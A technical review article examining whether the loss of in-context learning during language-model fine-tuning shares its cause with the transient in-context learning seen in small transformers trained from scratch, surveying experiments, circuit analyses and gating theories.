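# Whether in-context learning lost in fine-tuning is the same phenomenon as transient in-context learning in transformers trained from scratch

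## The two kinds of loss and what it would mean for them to be the same

In-context learning means using examples or information in a prompt to answer a question, without changing the model's weights. The weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they hold whatever the model retains from its training data. In-weights learning means answering from associations stored in the weights during training, without using the prompt's examples. Large language models do both. Nearly all of them are transformers, a type of neural network that reads a sequence of items (usually pieces of words) and predicts what comes next.

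Further training can weaken in-context learning. Researchers have seen this in small transformers trained from scratch on artificial tasks, and something similar in pretrained language models after fine-tuning. Whether both have the same cause is an open question, and part of the difficulty is deciding what would count as an answer.

### Two routes to one answer

Suppose a transformer is trained on pictures of handwritten characters, each labeled with a number. Character X always has the label 24, and character Y always has the label 25. The model then receives a prompt containing a picture of X followed by 24, a picture of Y followed by 25, and another picture of X with no label. It can produce 24 either by finding the earlier X and copying the number after it, or by using the link between X and 24 stored in its weights during training. The answer alone therefore doesn't show which method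 the model used.

Changing the prompt can reveal which ability a model is using. In a conflict test, the prompt and the training data give different answers. For example, if the labels in the prompt are swapped so that X now comes with 25 and Y with 24, in-context learning gives 25 for the final X and memory gives 24. An experimenter can also relabel the characters 0 and 1, which leaves the prompt as the only useful source, or remove X from the earlier part of the prompt, which leaves only memory. Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, used the last two changes to track the two abilities separately. They also warn that the abilities are often hard to separate, since in-context learning can depend partly on stored information.

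*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) identifies a hybrid of in-context and in-weights learning, called context-constrained in-weights learning. The model picks, from the labels in the prompt, the one it has memorized for the final picture. On the swapped prompt above, such a model answers 24, as would a model relying on memory alone. The two differ only when 24 is missing from the prompt, because the hybrid strategy then has no correct label to pick.

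Two properties of the training data make the choice of route possible. The data are memorizable, meaning that each input always has the same answer. The sequences are also bursty, meaning that the context contains examples of the same class as the query, the item the model must label.

### The two observations

In 2023, Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning on data of this kind rises and then fades within a single training run, a pattern called transience. Accuracy on prompts that require the context peaked and then declined, and in-weights learning slowly took over, while the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training minimizes, kept falling. This is puzzling because every training sequence in these experiments contained a usable example, so copying from the prompt would have solved the task throughout training.

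The loss in language models instead occurs during fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, narrower dataset after a model has been pretrained on a very large body of text. A few-shot prompt includes some worked examples of the task, while a zero-shot prompt includes none. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting In-Context Learning* (Lee, Sohn and Lee, 2026) describes fine-tuning as a way to avoid the computation that long prompts require, since the fine-tuned model can do its target task zero-shot. But fine-tuning can weaken in-context learning on other tasks. *Two-Stage LLM Fine-Tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) gave an early report of this effect in the language model mT5, which lost its few-shot performance on unseen tasks within a thousand steps of fine-tuning on one task. In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning*,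 Chan, Chen and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Google's Gemini Nano 1 on the home cities of eight people. Afterward, the model sometimes gave a memorized city even though the prompt had just given a different one.

### Three senses of "the same"

In the least demanding sense, the two losses are the same if both kinds of model change their behaviour in the same way, from giving the prompt's answer on a given test to giving the memorized one. To establish this, researchers would need to run the same tests on both kinds of model at several points in training, and to look at the wrong answers as well as the scores. If a model has come to rely on memory instead of the prompt, its wrong answers should be the memorized ones. If a model fine-tuned on true-or-false questions replies "True" to a trivia question, it has also failed to use its prompt, but it has not retrieved a memorized answer to that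 question.

Sameness can also mean that the same training pressure causes both losses. Since training works to lower the training loss, one has to explain why this would weaken in-context learning. The usual explanation of transience is that in-context learning competes with in-weights learning, which becomes accurate as the pairings recur and draws on the same resources in the network. Singh and colleagues offered preliminary evidence for this in 2023, and *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) traces such a competition in two-layer transformers. Showing that the same pressure operates in fine-tuning would require varying how memorizable the fine-tuning data is, while holding the answer format and the number of training steps constant, to see whether in-context learning declines more when the data is easier to memorize. Comparing the model before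 and after fine-tuning is not enough, because the format, the prompts and the memorized content all change together.

Not everyone accepts competition as the explanation of transience. *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning* (2026) treats transience as a form of underfitting. On this account, the training objective favours a memorizing solution from the start, and a partly trained model implements a simplified version of it. The simplified version happens to approximate a general solution that also works on new tasks, but further training removes the approximation. If this is correct, competition between mechanisms does not cause the early ability to fade, and any cause shared by the two losses would have to be something else.

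In the strictest sense, the two losses are the same if the same change happens inside the network. The relevant parts are attention heads, which carry information from one position in a sequence to another. An induction head is an attention head that finds an earlier match to the current token (a single item in the sequence) and copies what followed it. In 2025, Singh and colleagues found that the copying heads in the second layer of their two-layer transformers survived the disappearance of in-context learning almost unchanged. The first-layer heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to their own position. When the researchers inserted the second-layer weights from the end of training into earlier versions of the same network, the earlier behaviour largely remained. Showing that the same internal change happens in a language model would require comparable substitutions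 between versions saved during fine-tuning.

The closest comparison so far concerns instruction tuning, a common kind of fine-tuning that trains a model to carry out requests. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) examined the attention heads that determine whether a model uses the prompt or stored facts, in three pretrained models and their instruction-tuned versions. Mostly the same heads mattered in both versions, with an overlap of 0.60 to 0.82, where 1 would mean identical sets. The paper concludes that tuning reweighted the heads without replacing them. This only loosely resembles the reuse of second-layer heads in the small transformers. The study compared finished models, so it does not show how the change unfolded during tuning, and it tested general facts such as which sport an athlete plays. It therefore reveals little about what happens when fine-tuning itself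 supplies the memorized answers.

The two losses could be the same in one of these senses and different in another. The same pressure might act on different components in a two-layer network and in a language model with dozens of layers, so the losses could share a cause even if the affected attention heads differ. Matching scores would not prove a common cause either. Researchers disagree mainly about the pressure, and they use behaviour and internal changes as evidence.

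### Local loss, general loss and the choice of test

A loss of in-context learning can also be local or general. In a local loss, the model ignores the prompt only on inputs it has memorized. It might answer with a person's memorized home city when the prompt gives a different one, yet still learn an unfamiliar classification task from a few examples. In a general loss, it also learns worse from prompts about new inputs or tasks. The relabelling test for small transformers does not fully separate the two, because it puts new labels on familiar characters. A model could fail the test because it strongly associates those characters with their old labels, so testing whether it has lost the ability itself would require unfamiliar characters.

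Conflict tests are good at detecting local loss, but they measure which source the model follows when two sources conflict, and a model may retain an ability that it does not use in that situation. Few-shot benchmark scores can stay high while learning from examples declines. If the examples in a prompt label film reviews "positive" and "negative", a model can do well by using what those words already mean, without learning anything from the pairing of reviews and labels. Scores can also fall for reasons unrelated to memory, such as answers in the wrong format.

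The two kinds of test have given opposite results on the same models. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) compared Google's PaLM models with their instruction-tuned versions, Flan-PaLM. The conflict test reversed the labels in the prompt's examples and scored answers against the true labels, so accuracy below 50% meant that a model was following the reversed examples. PaLM's accuracy went as low as 31%, whereas Flan-PaLM's never fell below the level of guessing, which on its own would suggest that instruction tuning had damaged in-context learning. The other test replaced the labels with unrelated words such as "foo" and "bar". On this test the instruction-tuned models did better, and the smallest beat its untuned counterpart by 9.6%, which suggests an improvement. However, the tuning data included prompts with worked examples, so the improvement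 may not carry over to fine-tuning on zero-shot prompts.

The result can even depend on how the conflict is worded. When Pandere and colleagues inserted a false fact as one short sentence, the pretrained Llama model followed it in 67.5% of cases and the instruction-tuned version in 26.3%. When a longer, coherent passage supported the same falsehood, the figures were 98.3% and 95.4%. The tuned model could evidently still take its answer from the prompt, but it had become less likely to follow a bare assertion that contradicted a known fact, which many users would call an improvement. Training after pretraining doesn't always have this effect. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026), which covers 31 models, reports inconsistent shifts between model families.

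A similar problem arises with less adversarial measures. In *Attention Sensitivity Is Not Enough*, He and Hu (2026) gave the language model Llama-2-7B classification tasks with arbitrary labels and measured how much more accurate it was when the examples had the correct labels than when the labels were swapped. The gap was 0.306 before fine-tuning and 0.188 after 5,000 steps of ordinary fine-tuning, which suggests a partial loss, although the confidence intervals overlap. On a harder question-answering test, the fine-tuned model showed almost no gap. A third measure, of how much the model's attention shifts when the examples change, barely changed, from 0.516 to 0.500. Depending on the measure, one could report that fine-tuning reduced in-context learning, that the fine-tuned model had almost none, or that fine-tuning left it intact.

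### The shared-cause and separate-cause views

According to the shared-cause view, fine-tuning erodes in-context learning through the same competition with in-weights learning that produces transience. Chan and colleagues take this view, concluding from their fine-tuning experiment that in-context learning "can be transient even in real LLMs". A year earlier, Singh and colleagues wrote that transience had not yet been documented in large language models, and suggested that natural language might postpone it because it has a large number of distinct items with very uneven frequencies.

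On the separate-cause view, the loss after fine-tuning comes mainly from something other than what makes in-context learning transient in training from scratch. Wang and colleagues attribute the loss to format specialization, in which the model overfits to the form of the answers in its fine-tuning data. *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) attributes it to instruction data that seldom require the supplied context, so the model learns to give context less weight. Lee and colleagues, who use a simplified mathematical model of attention, attribute it to adjusting all the attention weights to suit zero-shot prompts.

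Calling Gemini Nano's loss of in-context learning "transient" presupposes that it has the same cause as the loss in the small transformers. In the small transformers, the word describes an ability that rises and falls within one training run on unchanging data. Gemini Nano already had the ability when fine-tuning began, and the new data differed from the data that had produced it.

The main results on the two sides do not contradict each other, because they concern different losses. Chan and colleagues ran a conflict test on memorized inputs, where a local loss would show. Wang and colleagues measured few-shot performance on unrelated tasks and found a general loss. Format specialization does not readily explain why a model would name a memorized city instead of another, since both answers have the same form. Defenders of the shared-cause view would have to explain the general loss by showing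 that memorizing a narrow dataset also impairs learning from prompts about topics absent from that dataset.

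## Experiments on transformers trained from scratch

Researchers who train small transformers from scratch control every property of the data, so they can test what causes transience. Most of their experiments build on *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2022), a study of why in-context learning appears. Its data come from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters with 20 drawings of each. Every sequence contains eight drawings, each followed by its label, and then a query drawing whose label the model must predict. In a bursty sequence, three drawings show the query's character and three show a second character, so the model can't succeed by repeating the most common label.

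Singh and colleagues adopted this design in 2023 and trained for up to 100 times as long. Their default model has 12 layers and a width of 64, meaning the network represents each item with 64 numbers at every layer. It trains on 1,600 characters, always with bursty sequences and fixed labels, for up to 50 million steps of 32 sequences each. They estimate that over 10^27 sequences are possible, so the same one almost never appears twice. But each of the 32,000 drawings serves as the query about 50,000 times in a full run of 1.6 billion sequences, which gives the model ample opportunity to store its label.

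The relabelling test shows the model four drawings of each of two characters and randomly assigns the characters the labels 0 and 1 in every sequence, so guessing is correct 50% of the time. The in-weights test leaves the query's character out of the context, and guessing is correct 1 time in 1,600.

In-context learning looked stable on fully bursty data in the 2022 experiments because they stopped after 500,000 steps, before it had peaked. In the longer 2023 runs, it peaked and then disappeared. The 2022 experiments had already produced a decline when some training sequences lacked the query's character. The context is no help in those sequences, so the model has to memorize, whereas the 2023 models did not have to.

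Accuracy on the in-weights test rose very slowly, even though the models labeled the training sequences perfectly. Singh and colleagues attributed this to the test's unfamiliar form, since every training sequence has the correct label in its context and the test sequences don't. When they added the correct label to the context, paired with the wrong drawing, accuracy was higher and began to rise sooner. The models had evidently stored something about each character, but they used it better when the context included the correct label.

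In the conflict test, which swaps two trained labels, models trained on 1,600 characters never followed the swapped labels more than half the time. Models trained on 12,800 characters did so for a while and then declined, while their performance on the gentler test, which uses labels 0 and 1, still showed no decline. The gentler test alone would have made in-context learning look stable.

### What speeds or slows the decline

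In-context learning declined at a similar rate at every model depth, and an 18-layer model reached a lower peak than the 12-layer one. Increasing the drawings per character from 10 to 20 and adding more characters both raised the peak, but more drawings made the decline steeper and more characters made it gentler. To compare the two kinds of variety, Singh and colleagues held the total at 256,000 drawings and trained one model on 12,800 characters with 20 drawings each and another on 1,600 characters with 160 each. The model with more characters learned better from context and kept the ability longer, perhaps because each character appears less often. That would fit the competition account, since rarer pairings should take longer to memorize.

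In-context learning also depends on how much frequency varies between characters. In natural language a few words are very common and most are rare, roughly following Zipf's law, under which an item's probability is proportional to its rank raised to the power −α. At α = 0, all items are equally common. At α = 1, in-context learning peaked much later and declined slowly, and a model stopped early had some of both abilities. At α = 2, a handful of characters dominated the data so much that in-context learning never appeared. Chan and colleagues likewise found stronger in-context learning as the number of rare classes grew. Singh and colleagues conclude that a moderate skew and a large number of classes both delay the decline of in-context learning but don't prevent it.

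To make the data slightly more like language, they replaced the drawings with the vectors that the Llama language models use to represent pieces of words. They grouped similar vectors into classes and gave each class a label. In-context learning was harder to obtain on these data, and it never appeared from one random starting point. Whenever it did appear, it later faded, and sooner than with drawings. This shows that transience doesn't depend on images, but it is only weak evidence about ordinary text because the task was still to look up a label.

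The most effective remedy was L2 regularization, which adds the squared size of the weights to the training loss and so favours small weights. Moderate regularization stopped the decline for as long as the experiments ran, and in-weights learning faded instead. Singh and colleagues infer that in-context learning needs smaller weights than storing thousands of pairings does. With a stronger penalty, in-context learning faded again, although in-weights learning never developed. So even in this setting, in-context learning can decline without being displaced by memory.

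They then penalized large weights in only one part of the network at a time. In-context learning still declined when they penalized the attention layers. It declined less when they penalized either the image encoder, which turns drawings into vectors, or the feed-forward layers, which process each position separately and where earlier research locates stored facts. Hindering memorization thus protects in-context learning, which is good evidence that memorization drives the decline. This doesn't show that the two abilities compete for the same parts of the network, because a model might also drop one working method for a better one built elsewhere.

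If in-context learning and memorization compete for room in the vectors that carry information between layers, wider models should lose less of their in-context learning. Singh and colleagues found that in-context learning peaked higher and declined more gently in wider models. Because width might help in-context learning directly, they also trained models on data solvable only from context and on data solvable only from memory. Greater width consistently improved memorization but not in-context learning, which suggests that on mixed data it helps by easing the competition. Singh and colleagues call this evidence preliminary, and each setting had only two runs.

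Extra capacity can also weaken in-context learning. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reconciling In-Context and In-Weight Learning via Dual Representation Space Encoding*, enlarged the output of the image encoder from 64 numbers to 512 and compressed it back to 64 before it reached the transformer. In-context learning almost vanished and in-weights learning improved substantially. They suspect that a richer description of each drawing lets the model solve the task from the query alone. If so, the effect of added capacity depends on whether it relieves the competition between in-context and in-weights learning or makes memorization easier.

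### The strategy that replaces in-context learning

In 2025, Singh and colleagues reproduced transience in a much smaller model to find out what changes inside the network. The model has two attention-only layers with eight heads each, and it reads only two labeled drawings before the query. The team created 12,800 training classes by flipping and rotating the Omniglot characters.

The experiments used four tests to distinguish the possible strategies. In the table, X, Y, A and B stand for characters that were always paired in training with the labels 24, 25, 7 and 8, respectively. The flip test is the swapped-label test described earlier, and the CIWL test is named after the hybrid strategy, context-constrained in-weights learning.

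| Test | Context | Query | In-context learning | Hybrid strategy (CIWL) | In-weights learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling | X 0, Y 1 | X | 0 | guesses 0 or 1 | 24 |
| Flip | X 25, Y 24 | X | 25 | 24 | 24 |
| CIWL | A 24, B 8 | X | guesses 24 or 8 | 24 | 24 |
| In-weights | A 7, B 8 | X | 7 or 8, both wrong | 7 or 8, both wrong | 24 |

In-context learning and CIWL coexisted from about 3 million to 20 million training sequences. On the flip test, the model at first mostly followed the pairings in the prompt, but by the end it always gave the memorized label. It also scored 98.7% on the CIWL test, where guessing gives 50%, but only 0.08% on the in-weights test, where guessing gives 0.008%. This means the model could hardly ever produce a memorized label that was missing from the prompt.

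The late strategy therefore still depends on the prompt, but only for the list of possible labels. Gemini Nano named memorized cities when its prompt had just given a different one, so it seems to have answered entirely from memory. If so, the fine-tuned model and the two-layer transformer ended up with different strategies, even though both gave memorized answers in a conflict test.

The switch in first-layer attention is small but enough to replace one strategy with the other. While the first-layer heads attend to the previous item, each label's position holds information about the drawing it belongs to. Second-layer heads at the query find the label whose drawing resembles the query and copy it. After the switch, the label's position no longer holds that information, and the second-layer heads instead find and copy the label that training linked to the query's character. Singh and colleagues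 suspect that the first layer has learned to turn each label into something like a typical drawing of its character, which would let the second layer match as before, but they could not verify this directly.

They checked the division of labour by removing connections from the fully trained network. Cutting the first layer's direct path to the output lowered the CIWL score only from 98.7% to 98.5%, so the first layer must act through the second. An attention head compares a query vector at its own position with a key vector at every available position, then carries over value vectors from the positions that match. Removing the first layer's contribution to the keys lowered the score to 57.5%, and removing its contribution to the values lowered it to 59.3%, but removing its contribution to the queries left it at 95.4%. The first layer therefore acts mainly on the items in the context, where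 the switch in attention takes place.

The researchers then swapped layers between versions of the network from different points in training to test whether that switch causes the change in behaviour. When they gave every earlier version the final second layer, in-context learning rose and fell as it had originally, apart from a flat stretch at the start. When they instead kept the first layer from one point in training and paired it with later second layers, behaviour stayed much as it had been at that point. The loss of in-context learning thus follows changes in the first layer. This is much stronger evidence than finding that attention patterns and accuracy change at about the same time.

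The shared second layer may also explain why in-context learning appears at all, even though the model finally settles on a different strategy. On data that only in-context learning could solve, the small network learned very slowly, but it learned quickly when the researchers gave it the finished second layer from an ordinary run. They also tried second layers from a network trained only on CIWL-type sequences, which in-context learning could not have shaped. These helped too, but only if they were taken between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into training. Later ones had probably become too specialized.

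Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition" because the slowly developing memory strategy, CIWL, provides parts that in-context learning needs and later takes over the first layer. CIWL can also develop without in-context learning. When the researchers prevented the first-layer heads from attending to the previous item, in-context learning never appeared, yet CIWL developed on nearly the same schedule.

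### Why memory wins, and how to prevent it

Singh and colleagues condensed this account into a small mathematical model. Four vectors, a, b, c and d, start at random values and learn by gradient descent to approach target vectors A, B, C and D. In-context learning needs a, b and c, while CIWL needs d, b and c. The shared vectors b and c stand for the second layer, and a and d for the two uses of the first. Up to scaling, the training loss is:

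L = (‖A⊗B⊗C − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖D⊗B⊗C − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

The symbol ⊗ is the tensor product, which multiplies every component of one vector by every component of the next. A strategy therefore works well only when all three of its vectors are nearly right. The expression in brackets measures the error of in-context learning plus a constant, μ, and the next factor measures the error of CIWL. Because the formula multiplies the two, progress on either strategy lowers the loss. The last term penalizes the network for having both a and d, and α sets the strength of this penalty.

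If the network perfects in-context learning and drops d, the bracket still equals μ, so some loss remains. If it perfects CIWL and drops a, the loss falls to zero. CIWL is therefore the better final solution whenever μ is above zero, but it is slower to learn because d has 160 components in the simulations and a has only 20. With μ and α both at 0.1, in-context learning forms first, and then a shrinks back toward zero as d improves. The real network has the same pattern, including a brief setback for CIWL while in-context learning forms.

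This agreement is weak support on its own, because the researchers built the competition and the final preference into the formula. But the model also predicts that if μ is zero, so that both strategies are equally good in the end, the one that forms faster should remain dominant permanently. Keeping in-context learning would then require data on which it works as well as memory does.

The query and the matching example are normally different drawings of the same character. This puts in-context learning at a disadvantage, because a model that learns from context has to match one variable drawing with another, while a memorizing model matches the query with a fixed label. Singh and colleagues removed this disadvantage by making the context example identical to the query. In-context learning then appeared and persisted, and accuracy on the flip test settled at 100%. With the same change, in-context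 learning also showed no sign of declining in the 12-layer setup of 2023, although the comparison run on ordinary data had not completely lost it by the same point in training either.

Each character still had 20 drawings and a fixed label in this experiment, so the data were as easy to memorize as before. Memorizable data alone therefore do not cause transience. In-context learning fades when memorizing eventually works better on the training task, even if only slightly. To extend this explanation to fine-tuning, one has to show that the fine-tuning data give memorizing such an advantage. Prompts without worked examples clearly do, since their context contains nothing to copy, but they resemble the 2022 sequences that lacked the query's character, where the model had to memorize and a decline in in-context learning was unsurprising.

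### Whether the loss extends to new characters

None of this settles whether the loss is local or general, because the relabelling tests of 2023 and 2025 appear to use characters that the model had seen in training, whereas the original few-shot task of 2022 used new ones. In 2023, Singh and colleagues said that they followed the earlier tests, but they did not state whether their characters were new. Two details suggest that the characters had appeared in training. Their worked example relabels two characters from a training sequence, and they justify the test by pointing out that training had not linked those drawings to those labels.

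*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, October 2026) reports the missing test, which measures in-context learning on characters held out of training. The researchers trained models on 1,613 Omniglot characters with fixed labels, then measured in-context learning only on ten reserved characters, with new labels in every sequence. Over 40 million steps, accuracy still rose early and then gradually declined while in-weights learning improved. The models had never trained on the reserved characters, so strong associations with old labels can't explain the decline. In this setting, the loss extends at least to new characters in a familiar kind of task.

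This result would follow from the circuit in the two-layer model. Once the first layer stops carrying information about a drawing to the label that follows it, the second layer cannot tell which label goes with which drawing, whether or not the character is familiar. Memorizing one set of items can therefore damage the ability to learn about others, and the shared-cause view requires the same link in language models. But Kapl and colleagues did not trace the circuits in their Omniglot models, so this explanation of their result is an inference.

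Kapl and colleagues mainly studied how a model acquires its depth. They compared ordinary 4-layer and 12-layer transformers with a looped model, which applies the same four layers three times, and a grown model. The grown model started with four layers. They copied its middle four layers at 50,000 steps and again at 100,000, and the copies then trained independently. The looped and grown models both retained more in-context learning and had less in-weights learning than the ordinary 12-layer model. Kapl and colleagues suggest that reusing early context-dependent computations makes them harder to displace.

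However, the grown model did no better than the ordinary 4-layer model it started from, so its advantage may come from starting shallow. Limited capacity to memorize could also explain the looped model's result, since that model has fewer independent weights. This explanation is less convincing for the grown model, which had 12 independent layers for nearly the whole run.

These results also complicate the earlier finding that depth makes little difference. Chen and colleagues found more in-context learning in 12-layer models than in 4-layer ones, the reverse of the October result. But they used checkpoints from the first 100,000 steps, when in-context learning is still emerging in this task. A deeper model could show more in-context learning at that point and still lose more of it later.

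Kapl and colleagues also trained language models with up to 3 billion weights. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the largest grown model scored about 7 percentage points higher than the ordinary one on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Ten of its twelve strongest induction heads descended, through copying, from two heads in the original four layers. Disabling induction heads reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. These comparisons connect how a model is built with how it uses context in real text, but they don't show that growth protects against transience, because there was only one training run of each kind and the researchers did not vary how easy the text was to memorize.

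### What the results leave open

The switch in first-layer attention can't be the cause of every case of transience. Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, reproduced transience in a transformer with one layer and a single attention head. Their model receives each example and its label as one combined item, so it needs no earlier head to combine them. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) reports transience in another one-layer transformer, trained on the Balls and Urns task, where induction heads never form. A memorizing and a generalizing solution could still compete in both models, but they would have to do so in different parts of the network. Looking for the same switch in a language model is therefore a poor test of whether the two losses have the same cause.

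In-context learning sometimes returns after it fades, as it did when Singh and colleagues added feed-forward layers to their two-layer model and gave it only five drawings per character. Partly for this reason, they restricted their main analysis to models without these layers. Language models have feed-forward layers, so the orderly replacement of one strategy by another may be partly due to the simplified network.

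For the small models, the case that memorization causes the decline is strong. Penalizing the parts that store memories slows the loss, and making the context as useful as memory prevents it. Researchers have no comparable set of interventions for a commercial language model, because they can't freely rearrange its pretraining data. But this control depends on simplified tasks, in which every answer is a single label and every sequence poses the same kind of problem. Text calls on many forms of in-context learning, from repeating a name to working out a new task from examples. A model predicting text can often use only the context, because the information is new to it, or only memory, because the text omits common knowledge. The exact-match result gives a reason to expect in-context learning to be more persistent in text, where a repeated word is the same token each time, although nobody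 can infer from Omniglot how much this matters. The models are also tiny, and the benefits of width suggest that larger ones might lose the ability much later, if at all.

The biggest gap in the comparison with fine-tuning is the lack of a second training stage. Singh and colleagues did switch data partway through one set of runs, but those models started with a memory strategy instead of in-context learning. They were first trained on sequences that only CIWL could solve, then moved to ordinary bursty data. Models that switched early briefly showed in-context learning, while those that switched after CIWL had fully formed never developed it, although it would have helped on the new data. An established memory strategy therefore kept in-context learning from forming, but the experiment does not show whether a newly learned memory strategy could remove established in-context learning.

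## Theories of why in-context learning gives way

A theory of transience should explain why a model stops using a method that still works. It can also be applied to a case that the from-scratch experiments left out, in which a model that already learns from context begins training on a small set of repeated examples. Four theories are detailed enough to apply to this case. They predict different outcomes, and differ even on whether the loss of in-context learning should be local or general. None of the papers states these predictions, so they have to be inferred from the mathematics.

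### A gate between memory and context

The model that Chan and colleagues analyse has three parts. A memorizer, g, keeps a separate entry for every query and ignores the rest of the prompt. An in-context predictor, h, knows nothing about individual queries. It averages the labels in the context, giving more weight to examples that resemble the query. A gate, α, then mixes the two:

f = αg + (1 − α)h

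The gate is a number between 0 and 1. At 1 the answer comes entirely from memory, and at 0 entirely from the context. The gate can take a different value for every input, meaning the whole sequence of context and query.

How well the memorizer does depends on how often it has seen the query. Chan and colleagues measure error by cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability given to the correct label. Suppose there are C possible labels and the query has appeared N times. A simple memorizer counts how often each label went with the query and adds one half to each count. Its expected loss exceeds the lowest achievable loss by at most about

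(C − 1)/2 × log(N)/N

with natural logarithms, and leaving out smaller terms of order 1/N. The lowest achievable loss is zero if the query always has the same label, and slightly higher if its labels are noisy. Memory therefore starts out poor and keeps improving.

More data does not help the in-context predictor in the same way. It works like a simplified induction head, with weights that fall off exponentially as examples become less similar to the query. A limit, B, on how sharply it can distinguish examples prevents it from putting all its weight on the right ones. Labels that differ from the correct one, which the paper calls irrelevant, always leak into the average. If k of the L labels in the context are irrelevant, the loss of h cannot fall below

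k(1 − εC) / (k + (L − k)e^(2√B)) + ε(C − 1)

where ε is a small probability that h gives to every label so that its loss stays finite. However long training lasts, this floor remains. While a query is still rare, h is the better predictor, and the gate selects it. Once the query has appeared often enough, the memorizer's loss drops below the floor and the gate switches to memory, provided that the labels are not too noisy.

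### How many sightings it takes

Chan and colleagues plot these bounds for eight context examples, ten classes, ε = 0.001 and B = 1, with each query receiving its usual label 99.9% of the time. With the same settings, the formulas give a rough idea of when the switch comes in the model, but they don't predict when it would come in a real network.

If four of the eight labels are irrelevant, h cannot fall below 3.96/33.56 + 0.009, or about 0.127. Label noise gives the memorizer an unavoidable loss of about 0.010, so it has the lower loss once 4.5 × log(N)/N drops below 0.117. That happens after the query has been seen roughly 200 times. If only one label is irrelevant, the lower limit on h is about 0.028, and the switch happens after the query has been seen roughly 1,900 times.

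Both figures are somewhat too high, because they come from comparing an upper bound for the memorizer with a lower bound for h. If the labels are perfectly consistent, the memorizer's loss after N sightings is exactly log((N + 5)/(N + ½)), which falls below the two floors after about 33 and 160 sightings. The limit on sharpness has an even larger effect. Raising B from 1 to 9 lowers the floor for four irrelevant labels from 0.127 to about 0.011, and most of what remains comes from ε. How long in-context learning lasts in this model therefore depends heavily on how precisely attention can pick out the right example, which is an assumption of the theory rather than a result.

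### Whether training could find the gate

The analysis so far assumes the gate has access to each predictor's performance on new data. During training, a network has only its losses on the examples it has received. Chan and colleagues address this with a regret argument. The model predicts each training example before learning from it, so each example tests the model on new data. Regret is the total loss over training minus the total loss of the best fixed predictor, chosen in hindsight.

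In their procedure, g and h each learn from their own losses, and the gate moves toward whichever has accumulated less loss on the input. The whole model's regret is then at most the regret of learning the gate plus the regret of learning the predictors. For problems this simple, gradient descent's regret grows more slowly than the number of examples, so the average excess loss shrinks to zero. The gate ends up selecting the better predictor for each input, but with some delay, because its running total of losses includes the memorizer's early mistakes.

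The argument does not cover how hard it is to learn h. More seriously for the present question, its bound on the gate's regret guarantees nothing in the Omniglot experiments. The bound grows with √(KT), where T is the number of training examples and K is the number of distinct sequences among them. Nearly every Omniglot sequence is new, so K is about as large as T. The gate would have to apply what it learned on one sequence to similar ones. Chan and colleagues give conditions under which this works, chiefly that the gate has finitely many parameters and that the loss is convex in them (bowl-shaped, with no false minima). Transformers do not generally satisfy the convexity condition.

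### Tests on common and rare classes

To see whether real transformers behave like the gating model, Chan and colleagues built a task with five common classes, which supply 90% of the queries, and five rare ones. Each class is a random direction in a 64-dimensional space, and each input is its class's direction plus noise. A sequence contains one labeled example followed by a query, and in 90% of sequences the two belong to the same class. The transformer has two layers with one attention head each.

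The researchers ran a conflict test in which they shifted all the labels. To measure how well each route could do by itself, they also trained two comparison transformers, one on sequences whose example always helped and one on sequences whose example never did.

With input noise of 0.2, in-context learning appeared and then vanished as the training set grew from 64 sequences to about a million. It vanished at about the size where the comparison memorizer caught up with the comparison context-reader. The model switched to memory for common classes first, so for a while it used memory for those and context for rare ones. A gate set separately for each input predicts this mix, which a single switch for the whole model would not produce. With noise of 0.4, the memorizer never caught up, and in-context learning persisted. Raising the number of rare classes from 5 to 95 delayed the loss of in-context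 learning. A recurrent network, which has no attention, followed the same general pattern, so the explanation may not be specific to transformers.

Most of these results compare separate models trained on datasets of different sizes, so they don't quite show transience, which is a decline within one run. A test on Omniglot with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones did show such a decline. In all three runs, in-context learning on the rare characters rose and then fell within 100,000 updates. By the end, each rare character had appeared in training only about 200 times. Each common character had appeared that often after about 200 updates, and in-context learning never emerged for the common characters.

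One result in the paper contradicts the theory. When the researchers added heavy noise to the Omniglot images, the comparison model that memorized never did better than the one that used context, yet the main transformer still lost in-context learning as the dataset grew. Something other than memorization being more accurate must have contributed to the loss.

### When the context always contains the answer

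In these tests, one sequence in ten had a useless context. Memory could solve every sequence, so it was bound to replace use of the context eventually. In 2023, Singh and colleagues had observed transience on sequences that always contained a usable example, where memory lacked this advantage. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their theory leaves this case open. If the context has no irrelevant labels, the first part of the floor disappears and only the artificial smoothing from ε remains. Both predictors then approach the same loss, and nothing in the model would make the gate favour either.

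Their experiments did not settle the matter. They trained transformers on 10 million sequences whose context always helped. In the synthetic task, with a single context example, in-context learning persisted for millions of updates. On Omniglot, where one of the two context examples was irrelevant, it weakened after a few million updates but did not disappear. They could not measure which route was better, because a transformer trained only on helpful contexts may still memorize, so its performance cannot show what the context alone would achieve.

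They suggest two ways in which memory could still gain an advantage. One is soft attention, which Singh and colleagues had suspected in their own models. It would keep h above some minimum even when the right example is present. This agrees with the later finding that in-context learning persisted once the matching example was identical to the query, since a perfect match is easier to pick out. The other is a smooth gate. If α cannot change abruptly between similar inputs, the inputs on which memory is better will pull it toward memory on nearby inputs where both work equally well.

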